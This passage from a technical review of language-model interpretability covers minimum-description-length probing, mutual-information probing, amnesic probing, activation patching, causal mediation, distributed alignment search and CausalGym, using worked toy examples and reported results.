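Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, so labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take few bits. But Bob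 does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help it, and costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

$$L=n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{block }b}\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

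Here $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, *B* is the number of blocks, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an activation vector and its label, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all blocks before block *b*. This invented example has 1,000 nouns, each labelled "singular" or "plural". The probabilities are those the probe gives to the correct labels.

| Block | Real labels | Cost | Random labels | Cost |
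|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | no probe | 100 bits | no probe | 100 bits |
| Next 300 | 0.80 | 97 bits | 0.50 | 300 bits |
| Last 600 | 0.95 | 44 bits | 0.60 | 442 bits |
| Total | | 241 bits | | 842 bits |

A probe that learns from few examples needs fewer bits to encode the early blocks of labels. With random labels, the early blocks would still take many bits, even if the probe eventually memorised the labels perfectly.

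Their "variational" version sends the probe explicitly:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α of likely weights, and training finds a distribution β of weights that work. A weight whose exact value hardly matters takes few bits to send. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels once Bob has the probe.

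Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The online code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the random labels took far more bits to encode. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels with eight of ten probe designs, but the random labels needed a longer code with all ten. The variational version also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real labels, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. In a separate experiment,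 giving ELMo random weights above its word vectors lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the code from 192,000 bits to 294,000.

ELMo's first layer is the better source of parts of speech when measured by code length, but the second is better when measured by selectivity. Selectivity can rise because words become harder to recognise, even if parts of speech become no easier to read. The code length for the real labels measures more directly how easily a probe can read them, but it still depends on the kind of probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) therefore recommends reporting accuracy and complexity together over a range of probes, because a researcher can game either measure alone.

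### Can activations hold more grammar than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should not weaken their probes at all. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about a grammatical label *T*:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

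*H* is uncertainty in bits. No probe can have an average loss below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest one. This definition does not distinguish a probe that "reads" the grammar from one that "learns" the task. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to count memorising against a probe, since people have to memorise words too. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table.

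Their main argument has three steps. A network computes its activations from the sentence *S*, and computation cannot add information about the label, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R). Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. Recovering the sentence is also a computation and cannot add information either, so I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S). Therefore

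$$I(T;R)=I(T;S)$$

BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so researchers with perfect probes would learn about the language but nothing about BERT.

Real probes are imperfect, and this distorted some of the study's own estimates. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, whose vectors ignore context, in 11 languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's true figure cannot be higher, because its activations also identify the word and so contain at least as much information as the fastText vector. The probes could not learn to extract all of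 that information from limited data. For the type of link between two words, BERT was ahead in every language, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and they urge others to define "easier". *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition. Its example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to an opponent who cannot decrypt it. The theory fixes a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and counts only the information that the best member of the family can use:

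$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big]$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information and the equality above holds. If $\mathcal V$ is restricted, computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this violates no law, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

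*Conditional probing* (2021) uses the definition to measure how much usable information a layer adds to a baseline *B*, such as the word vectors. One probe receives *B* and the layer's activations, and another receives *B* and zeros. The difference in their losses is the usable information the layer adds.

This answers the argument of Pimentel and colleagues, because a network's later layers are also limited in how they can extract information from earlier ones. A layer that turns "The keys to the cabinet" into a vector from which one matrix can extract "plural" has made that information easier to use, even though the input already contained the word "keys". The choice of $\mathcal V$ is the weak point, because researchers usually pick linear predictors for convenience, and a transformer's later layers may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

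### Properties that the training task does not need

A probe may easily extract information that plays no part in a model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected the 102,452 in which both sentences had a singular subject. Representing the subject's number does not help a network classify these pairs, because the number never varies. They trained one network on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs from the full collection, then probed both. They also made a set with only past-tense verbs and one with only singular objects.

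The probes did about equally well on both networks. For a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states, the probe recovered the subject's number with 79.5% accuracy when the LSTM had ordinary training and 78.8% when it was trained on singular subjects alone. For tense, the figures were 82.9% and 82.8%. Guessing would give 50%. The probe could not have memorised the words that carried the property, because they differed between its training and test sentences.

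The networks had started from pre-trained word vectors, which already contain a good deal of grammar. Starting from random vectors lowered the probes' accuracy for subject number to 68.5% after ordinary training, but accuracy was no lower after training on singular subjects (69.1%). Some plural subjects probably remained in the singular-only training data, because the team selected it with an automatic parser whose labels for subject number matched those of an existing probing benchmark only 88% of the time.

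An artificial task avoids that problem. The networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The team inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, and probes still detected it well above chance. The probes were less accurate on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain details they do not need.

None of these networks was a transformer or a language model. A language model needs grammatical number to predict verb forms, so number is relevant to its training. Number may still be irrelevant at a particular layer or position, as Lasri and colleagues found in the last four layers of BERT.

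### Thirty-two models compared

If a probe's score measures grammatical knowledge that a model relies on, models with higher scores should do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this with 32 open-weight transformers of up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one of them, including models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, predict the next word. Seven process text in both directions, as BERT does, and four are versions of T5, which has one component for processing the input and another for generating the output.

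The team trained its probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text, using dependency trees from an automatic parser. They subtracted each word's initial vector from its activations at every later layer to reduce the influence of word meaning. They trained three linear probes for each model. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe predicts distances between words in the tree. The "orthogonal" variant rotates the activations and rescales each dimension. The "head word" probe picks the word that each word depends on, so it must also predict the direction of the link. The team trained the structural and head word probes on every layer and kept the best layer for each, usually in the first half of the network. They trained the orthogonal probe only on the structural probe's best layer.

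The grammar test was BLiMP, with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena. One agreement pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The probes read only the grammatical sentences, and their score is the proportion of correct links. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line through 32 points, one per model:

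$$\text{BLiMP accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{probe score}+\varepsilon$$

| Sentences | Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| All of BLiMP | Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| All of BLiMP | Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Structural | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Head word | −0.205 | 1.0 | 0.041 |
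| Anaphor agreement | Structural | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |

Adjusted R² estimates how much of the difference between models the probe score accounts for. It can fall slightly below zero when there is no relation. For BLiMP as a whole, no probe accounted for more than 5%. For subject-verb agreement, the slopes were slightly negative but far from statistically significant.

The exception was anaphor agreement, the choice between forms like "herself" and "themselves", where the structural and orthogonal probes both had a significant relation with accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result. They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. This probe should not measure syntax, yet its score accounted for 30% of the differences in accuracy on irregular word forms. One good fit is weak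 evidence when so many phenomena are tested on only 32 models.

### Were the two tests comparable?

Scoring a probe on the whole tree may measure the wrong thing. To choose the verb in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model needs the link between "prints" and "aggravate", and the other links hardly matter. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues checked only whether the structural probe found the link that mattered, using two difficult sets of agreement sentences and two of questions with a displaced object. In three of the four sets, the probe's outcome (finding the link or not) matched the model's (passing the pair or not) in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. This is close to the rate expected by chance. If a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model passes 70% of the pairs, the two outcomes will match 54% of the time even if they are unrelated.

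For each model, they also compared the probe's scores on sentences the model got right with its scores on sentences the model got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the sentences they got right.

The models' accuracies on BLiMP as a whole lie within about ten percentage points of one another, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict, although the spread was wider on the four difficult sets. Timing is a more serious problem. A model that predicts the next word has to choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" at "vase", before it has read the verb. The probe measures the distance between "prints" and the verb, using activations computed only after the model has read the verb. It therefore tests whether the model connects a verb to its subject afterwards, not whether the subject's number was available when the model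 predicted the verb. The probe also reads only one layer, while the choice of verb may depend on others.

There is some evidence that better-matched measures do predict behaviour. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that a property's description length was related to whether a model's predictions followed that property.

Agarwal and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the lack of predictive power "preempts" the question of whether models use the representations. Comparing models cannot settle that question. A probe on the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found would have predicted few of the LSTM's errors, although the network used those units. The study does rule out the common practice of treating a high tree score as a measure of how well a model handles grammar, and its recommendation to use minimal pairs instead is sound.

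### What a probe can still establish

Belinkov concluded in a 2022 review that absolute claims about the quality of a model's representations are hard to defend, but that comparisons are possible. With the same probe, data and controls, a researcher can show that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, or from a trained network than from an untrained one. Engineers applied one such result, that lower layers deal mainly with local phenomena, when they redesigned a question-answering system so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately.

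A probe's failure can also be informative, though less so if the probe is simple. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, point out that when a probe fails, the property may be missing or may have a more complex, non-linear form. The property is more likely to be missing if stronger probes with plenty of data also fail. Probes can also test only for properties that someone has thought of and labelled, so in practice they have often been limited to English and the categories of existing treebanks.

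The direction a probe finds in the activations may be its most useful result for studying mechanisms, because researchers can move the activations along that direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Giulianelli and colleagues did.

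## 2020 to 2025: changing activations to test causes

Probing alone cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds, so researchers test this by changing the model's activations and observing the output. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word. Giulianelli and colleagues had already tested an LSTM by changing its activations in 2018. From 2020, others developed more general methods that either erase information from activations or swap activations between sentences.

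### Erasing what a probe can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe, with weight matrix *W*, to predict the property.
2. Project every activation vector onto the nullspace of *W*, which contains the vectors *h* for which *Wh* = 0. This probe can then no longer tell the labels apart.
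3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the projected vectors and compare its predictions with the original ones.

For a probe that uses one direction, given by a vector *w* of length 1, the projection is

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

The two-neuron probe from the section on early probes compares the first activation with the second, so its direction is (1, −1). Projecting out this direction replaces both activations with their average. "Key" at (3, 1) and "keys" at (1, 3) both move to (2, 2), while "dog" and "dogs" both move to (4.5, 4.5). This removes grammatical number but keeps the two nouns distinct. One round of projection is enough here, whereas BERT spreads most properties over many directions.

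The first experiment used the output of BERT's last layer. The word to be predicted was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it, which it did 94% of the time. As a control, the team removed the same number of directions at random.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
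| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would (about 59%), yet removing that information did no harm. BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was not significantly related to the damage from removal.

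The results for the 12 parts of speech are the most convincing, because random removal did little damage. When the team hid the word from BERT, removing part-of-speech information mainly affected function words, with accuracy falling from 78% to 4% for conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". The removal did most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read a hidden word's part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

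Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels matter for word prediction, but their evidence is weak because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little information of any kind. When the words were hidden, the procedure erased everything, and accuracy fell to 4.7% whether the directions were targeted or random.

The main objection to the method is that it removes more than the target property. For example, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so erasing the role also erases some of the position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Word accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels. Even a full recovery does not prove that nothing else was removed, because a retrained model can use the labels to make up for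 other losses. The method can also remove too little, since it erases only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers sometimes recovered the property. They advise caution about causal conclusions.

Researchers can also reverse a property instead of erasing it. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment on agreement across a relative clause, in which Ravfogel and colleagues altered BERT's activation at a masked verb so that it encoded the verb as inside or outside the clause. If BERT uses this information to find the subject, the wrong setting should cause more agreement errors and the right one fewer. Millière and Buckner take the experiment to confirm that BERT uses the information this way.

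### Swapping activations within a minimal pair

Activation patching needs no probe. For "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record the probabilities of "is" and "are".
3. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" again, but replace one component's activation with the value saved in run 1. The later parts of the model then work from the replaced value. Record the probabilities again.

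Repeating run 3 for every component shows which components can move the model towards the plural verb. The two sentences differ only in the subject's number, so the saved activation differs from the original only in ways that depend on number. The saved activation is also a value that the component produces, which zero may not be.

This table reuses the invented probabilities from the first section and adds two patched runs. The last column lists the verbs in the same order in every row.

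| Run | p(is) | p(are) | ln(p(is)/p(are)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The key…" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.00 |
| "The keys…" | 0.03 | 0.12 | −1.39 |
| "The key…" with one neuron from "The keys…" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| "The keys…" with that neuron from "The key…" | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Changing the subject lowers the log ratio by 4.39. Patching the neuron alone lowers it by 1.39, or 32% of that.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, related such experiments to an established theory of causes. In its standard example, a drug affects a disease directly, but it also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator. In a language model, the change of subject corresponds to the drug, the neuron to the aspirin and the choice of verb to the patient's health. If *y* is p(are)/p(is),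 the three effects are

$$\text{total}=\frac{y_{\text{keys}}}{y_{\text{key}}}-1,\qquad \text{indirect}=\frac{y_{\text{key, neuron from keys}}}{y_{\text{key}}}-1,\qquad \text{direct}=\frac{y_{\text{keys, neuron from key}}}{y_{\text{key}}}-1$$

Run 3 of activation patching measures the indirect effect, the part that passes through the neuron. The direct effect is the effect of changing the subject while keeping the neuron at its old value. In the example, the total effect is 4/0.05 − 1 = 79, the indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is 19, since the two parts need not sum to the total. A researcher can measure these effects by running the model on both sentences, whereas a medical trial can only estimate them because no patient can both take and not take the drug.

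Vig and colleagues used activation patching to study gender bias. They replaced "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" and measured how the odds of "he" against "she" changed. In a related test on GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them. Others later refined patching to test single connections between components and to extract whole circuits.

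### Agreement neurons in six sentence structures

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied mediation analysis to subject-verb agreement. They tested Transformer-XL, XLNet and five sizes of GPT-2 on 300 sentence beginnings for each of six structures. In two structures the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In the other four, one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase ("The mother behind the cars approves") or a relative clause separates them. A "neuron" in this study is one coordinate of a layer's output.

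GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. If all sentences were alike, these effects would correspond to an average agreement gap of about 3.5 to 4.3. Larger models did not have larger effects. Adverbs increased the effect, probably because they signal that a verb is coming, and phrases containing another noun reduced it.

Finlayson and colleagues then patched neurons one at a time and averaged the largest 5% of the indirect effects in each layer. In GPT-2, when the subject and verb were adjacent, the effect rose through the last layers. With even one adverb between them, it peaked in the initial word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero in the last layers. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns. In XLNet, the effect fell to zero in the last layers for every structure. The team concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL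 have two agreement mechanisms and XLNet has one.

There may be a simpler explanation. Vig and colleagues, whose method the study follows, patched neurons at the word they had changed. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they patched at the subject. When the subject comes right before the verb, GPT-2 predicts the verb from the subject's position, so even the last layer there affects the prediction. When another word intervenes, GPT-2 predicts the verb from that word's position, and the last layer at the subject can't affect the prediction. The effect must then fall to zero at the last layer, even if the model has only one mechanism. XLNet predicts a missing word from a separate position, which would account for its single pattern.

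Results for attention heads were inconclusive, with positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled out. Vig and colleagues patched attention weights, which determine where a head gets its information. A plural subject may change the information a head carries without changing where it attends, so patching the weights could miss the head's contribution.

The study also found that similar structures shared more of their top neurons than dissimilar ones. The team chose to display layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium because the pattern there matched linguists' categories most closely. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), later causal studies of shared mechanisms mostly located effects by token, and left open how far structures share attention heads.

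### Causal abstraction

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the computation, written as a small causal model. For agreement, this model could have one internal variable, *N*, which records whether the subject is singular or plural and determines the verb form. The researcher aligns *N* with some part of the network and tests whether changing that part has the same effect as changing *N*.

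The test is an interchange intervention, which patches a value from a "source" input into the run on a "base" input. The two inputs need not be a minimal pair. If the base is "The key to the cabinet" and the source is "The boys near the car", the intervention sets *N* to plural in the causal model, which then outputs "are". The network passes if it also gives "are" a higher probability than "is" when the aligned activation from the source is patched in.

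Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the formal condition. Let τ translate the network's states into values of the causal model's variables. The causal model $\mathcal H$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal L$ if, for every input *x* and every intervention that sets part of the network *I* to a value *i*,

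$$\tau\big(\mathcal L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=\mathcal H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Intervening in the network and then translating the result into the causal model must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the causal model. Real networks rarely meet this condition, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the two outputs agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% as an exact abstraction and anything lower as an approximate one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are the same input.

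Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how a correct hypothesis can fail this test. The network has to answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

$$h_1=x_1\cos20^\circ-x_2\sin20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin20^\circ+x_2\cos20^\circ$$

and answers "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. It is always right. Suppose $h_1$ stores the first input. Taking $h_1$ from the input (1, 1), where it is 0.60, and patching it into the run on (0, 1), where $h_2$ is 0.94, should turn the answer to "true". But the sum is only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Each neuron contains a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the pair $(h_1,h_2)$ back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and swapping these passes every test.

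### Learning which direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns such a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. The algorithm is:

1. Choose a causal model, a place in the network, and the number *k* of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
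2. Start with a random rotation matrix *R*.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input. Rotate both activation vectors, replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and finish the base run:

$$h^*=R^{\top}\big((I-M)Rh_b+MRh_s\big)$$

Here *M* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero.
4. Compare the network's output with the causal model's, and adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's parameters stay fixed.
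5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy.

If *k* is 1, the swap needs only a direction *a*, given by a vector of length 1:

$$h^*=h_b+(a\cdot h_s-a\cdot h_b)\,a$$

In the two-neuron example, if the base is "key" at (3, 1), the source is "dogs" at (4, 5), and the direction is (1, −1) scaled to length 1, the result is (1.5, 2.5). The second activation is now larger than the first, which indicates plural, while their sum is still 4, as it was for "key".

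Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The causal model first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two answers. DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy, while the best one found by searching over groups of whole neurons reached 60%. These figures come from the data used to learn the rotation.

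In a second test, on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the team could split the subspace, with 98% accuracy, into two parts that stored the identities of the two words. The subspace did not need to contain the entailment relation, because later layers could work it out from the words. Even a perfect score can therefore be misleading about what a subspace represents.

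Researchers using DAS also have to choose *k*, the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns *k* along with the rotation.

### CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction in *CausalGym*. They built 29 tasks, 28 of them from an existing collection of grammar tests, and tested nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of grammatical sentence beginnings that require different next words, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators".

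For every layer and part of the sentence, each method used 400 examples to find one direction in the residual stream. The team then swapped the activations along this direction in 100 new examples. The score is the change in the log ratio of the probabilities of the two possible next words. The patched neuron in the table above would score 1.39. For each layer, the team took the score from the best part of the sentence, then averaged these scores over layers and tasks.

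A direction learned directly from the model's outputs might force a result unrelated to the model's own mechanism. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, replacing the two correct next words with "dog" and "give". Selectivity is again the difference between the results on the real task and the control.

| Method | Effect, 14M | Effect, 1B | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 1B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
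|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 10.74 | 9.95 | 3.34 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 4.24 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 1.04 | 3.17 | 2.91 | 3.09 | 2.85 |
| Two clusters (k-means) | 0.50 | 2.13 | 1.87 | 1.85 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variance (PCA) | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
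| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model. But much of that effect came from its ability to make models produce arbitrary outputs, and in models with at least 160 million parameters the linear probe was more selective than DAS. This partly restores confidence in probes, because the directions they find change the model's behaviour even though nobody trained them to.

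Arora and colleagues also followed two constructions through the training of Pythia-1B. In the first, a negative subject permits "any", as in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". If the subject were "The athlete", the last word would be "some". By step 1,000 of training, swapping activations at "No" or "The" and at the main verb affected the model's prediction. By step 2,000 the auxiliary "has" also mattered in the middle layers, and by step 3,000 so did "that". In the trained model, the information about negation moves from the subject to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb.

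The second construction involves questions and similar clauses with a displaced object. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is complete, but with "that" instead of "who" it needs another word at the end, such as "him". The effect first appeared around step 2,000, at "who" or "that", the next "the" and the final word. After step 10,000, it also appeared at the main verb.

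In both cases, the model first moved information almost directly to where it was needed and later added intermediate stops. DAS alone would be weak evidence for this because it found some effect even in the untrained model, but the linear probe mostly identified the same positions.

### Can a swap create the mechanism it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with one input *x* and three hidden units:

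$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3$$

The output always equals the input, which reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, meaning its activation is always zero.

A base input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the base state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the third unit hasn't changed. This happens because the swap adds half of the difference in the first unit to the second unit, which can affect the output.

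This can easily happen inside an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so changes along at least three quarters of the directions in its activation space have no effect. Makelov and colleagues looked for the phenomenon in sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find single directions that carry the order of the two names. Scores measure how much of the model's preference for the right name the swap removed, and a score above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

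| Swap | In the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole block did not produce the intended effect. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output should make no difference if the mechanism is real, but it removed most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps there less prone to the problem, so it is less of a concern for CausalGym, which makes all its swaps in the residual stream.

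*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would accept. It attributes the practical cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network supports part of this reply. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, describing its hidden layer in rotated coordinates turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, and the original third unit no longer looks special. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The tests therefore remain useful for locating a mechanism within a model.

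### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues used rotations, but their definition of a distributed interchange intervention allows any invertible map between activations and variables. A successful alignment is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible. Activations practically identify the sentence, as Pimentel and colleagues argued in their work on probes, so a sufficiently flexible map could assign each sentence whatever values the causal model requires. The map would then do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, so the earlier concern about powerful probes also applies to interventions.

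Even rotations have some of this freedom. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was many times larger than the input. They took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is fair for the small networks, but the results from the large ones show why a high score needs to be compared with the score for an untrained network or an arbitrary task. These comparisons and the use of simple maps are the main practical safeguards. Neither settles how simple a map should be, since a model could store a variable in a form that no rotation isolates.

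*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris, 2025) proposes using linguistic theory to decide which alignment maps to allow. It cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) for the point that these maps are almost unconstrained. Researchers would consider only subspaces that fit a known linguistic rule, predict the effect of switching the rule off or on, and measure how localized the mechanism is.

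One example is a Turkish sound rule that changes *n* to *ŋ*, the final sound of "sing", before *g*. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off should turn "seŋge" into "senge", and forcing it on should turn "sende" into "seŋde". Changing a feature that merely correlates with the rule should not produce these errors.

The proposal, a workshop poster without experimental results, would make alignments easier to refute. It could also lead researchers to miss mechanisms that no linguist would propose. For example, the ten last-noun units that Lakretz and colleagues found in their LSTM mattered for agreement but correspond to no rule of English grammar.

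## 2021 to 2025: circuits in small transformers

Activation patching and distributed alignment search usually test one place in a network at a time. But subject-verb agreement requires a chain of steps, from detecting the subject's number to raising the score of the right verb. From 2021, researchers tried to extract such chains from small transformers, most often GPT-2 small. They called the chains circuits, a term from work on image classifiers.

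### A transformer as a graph

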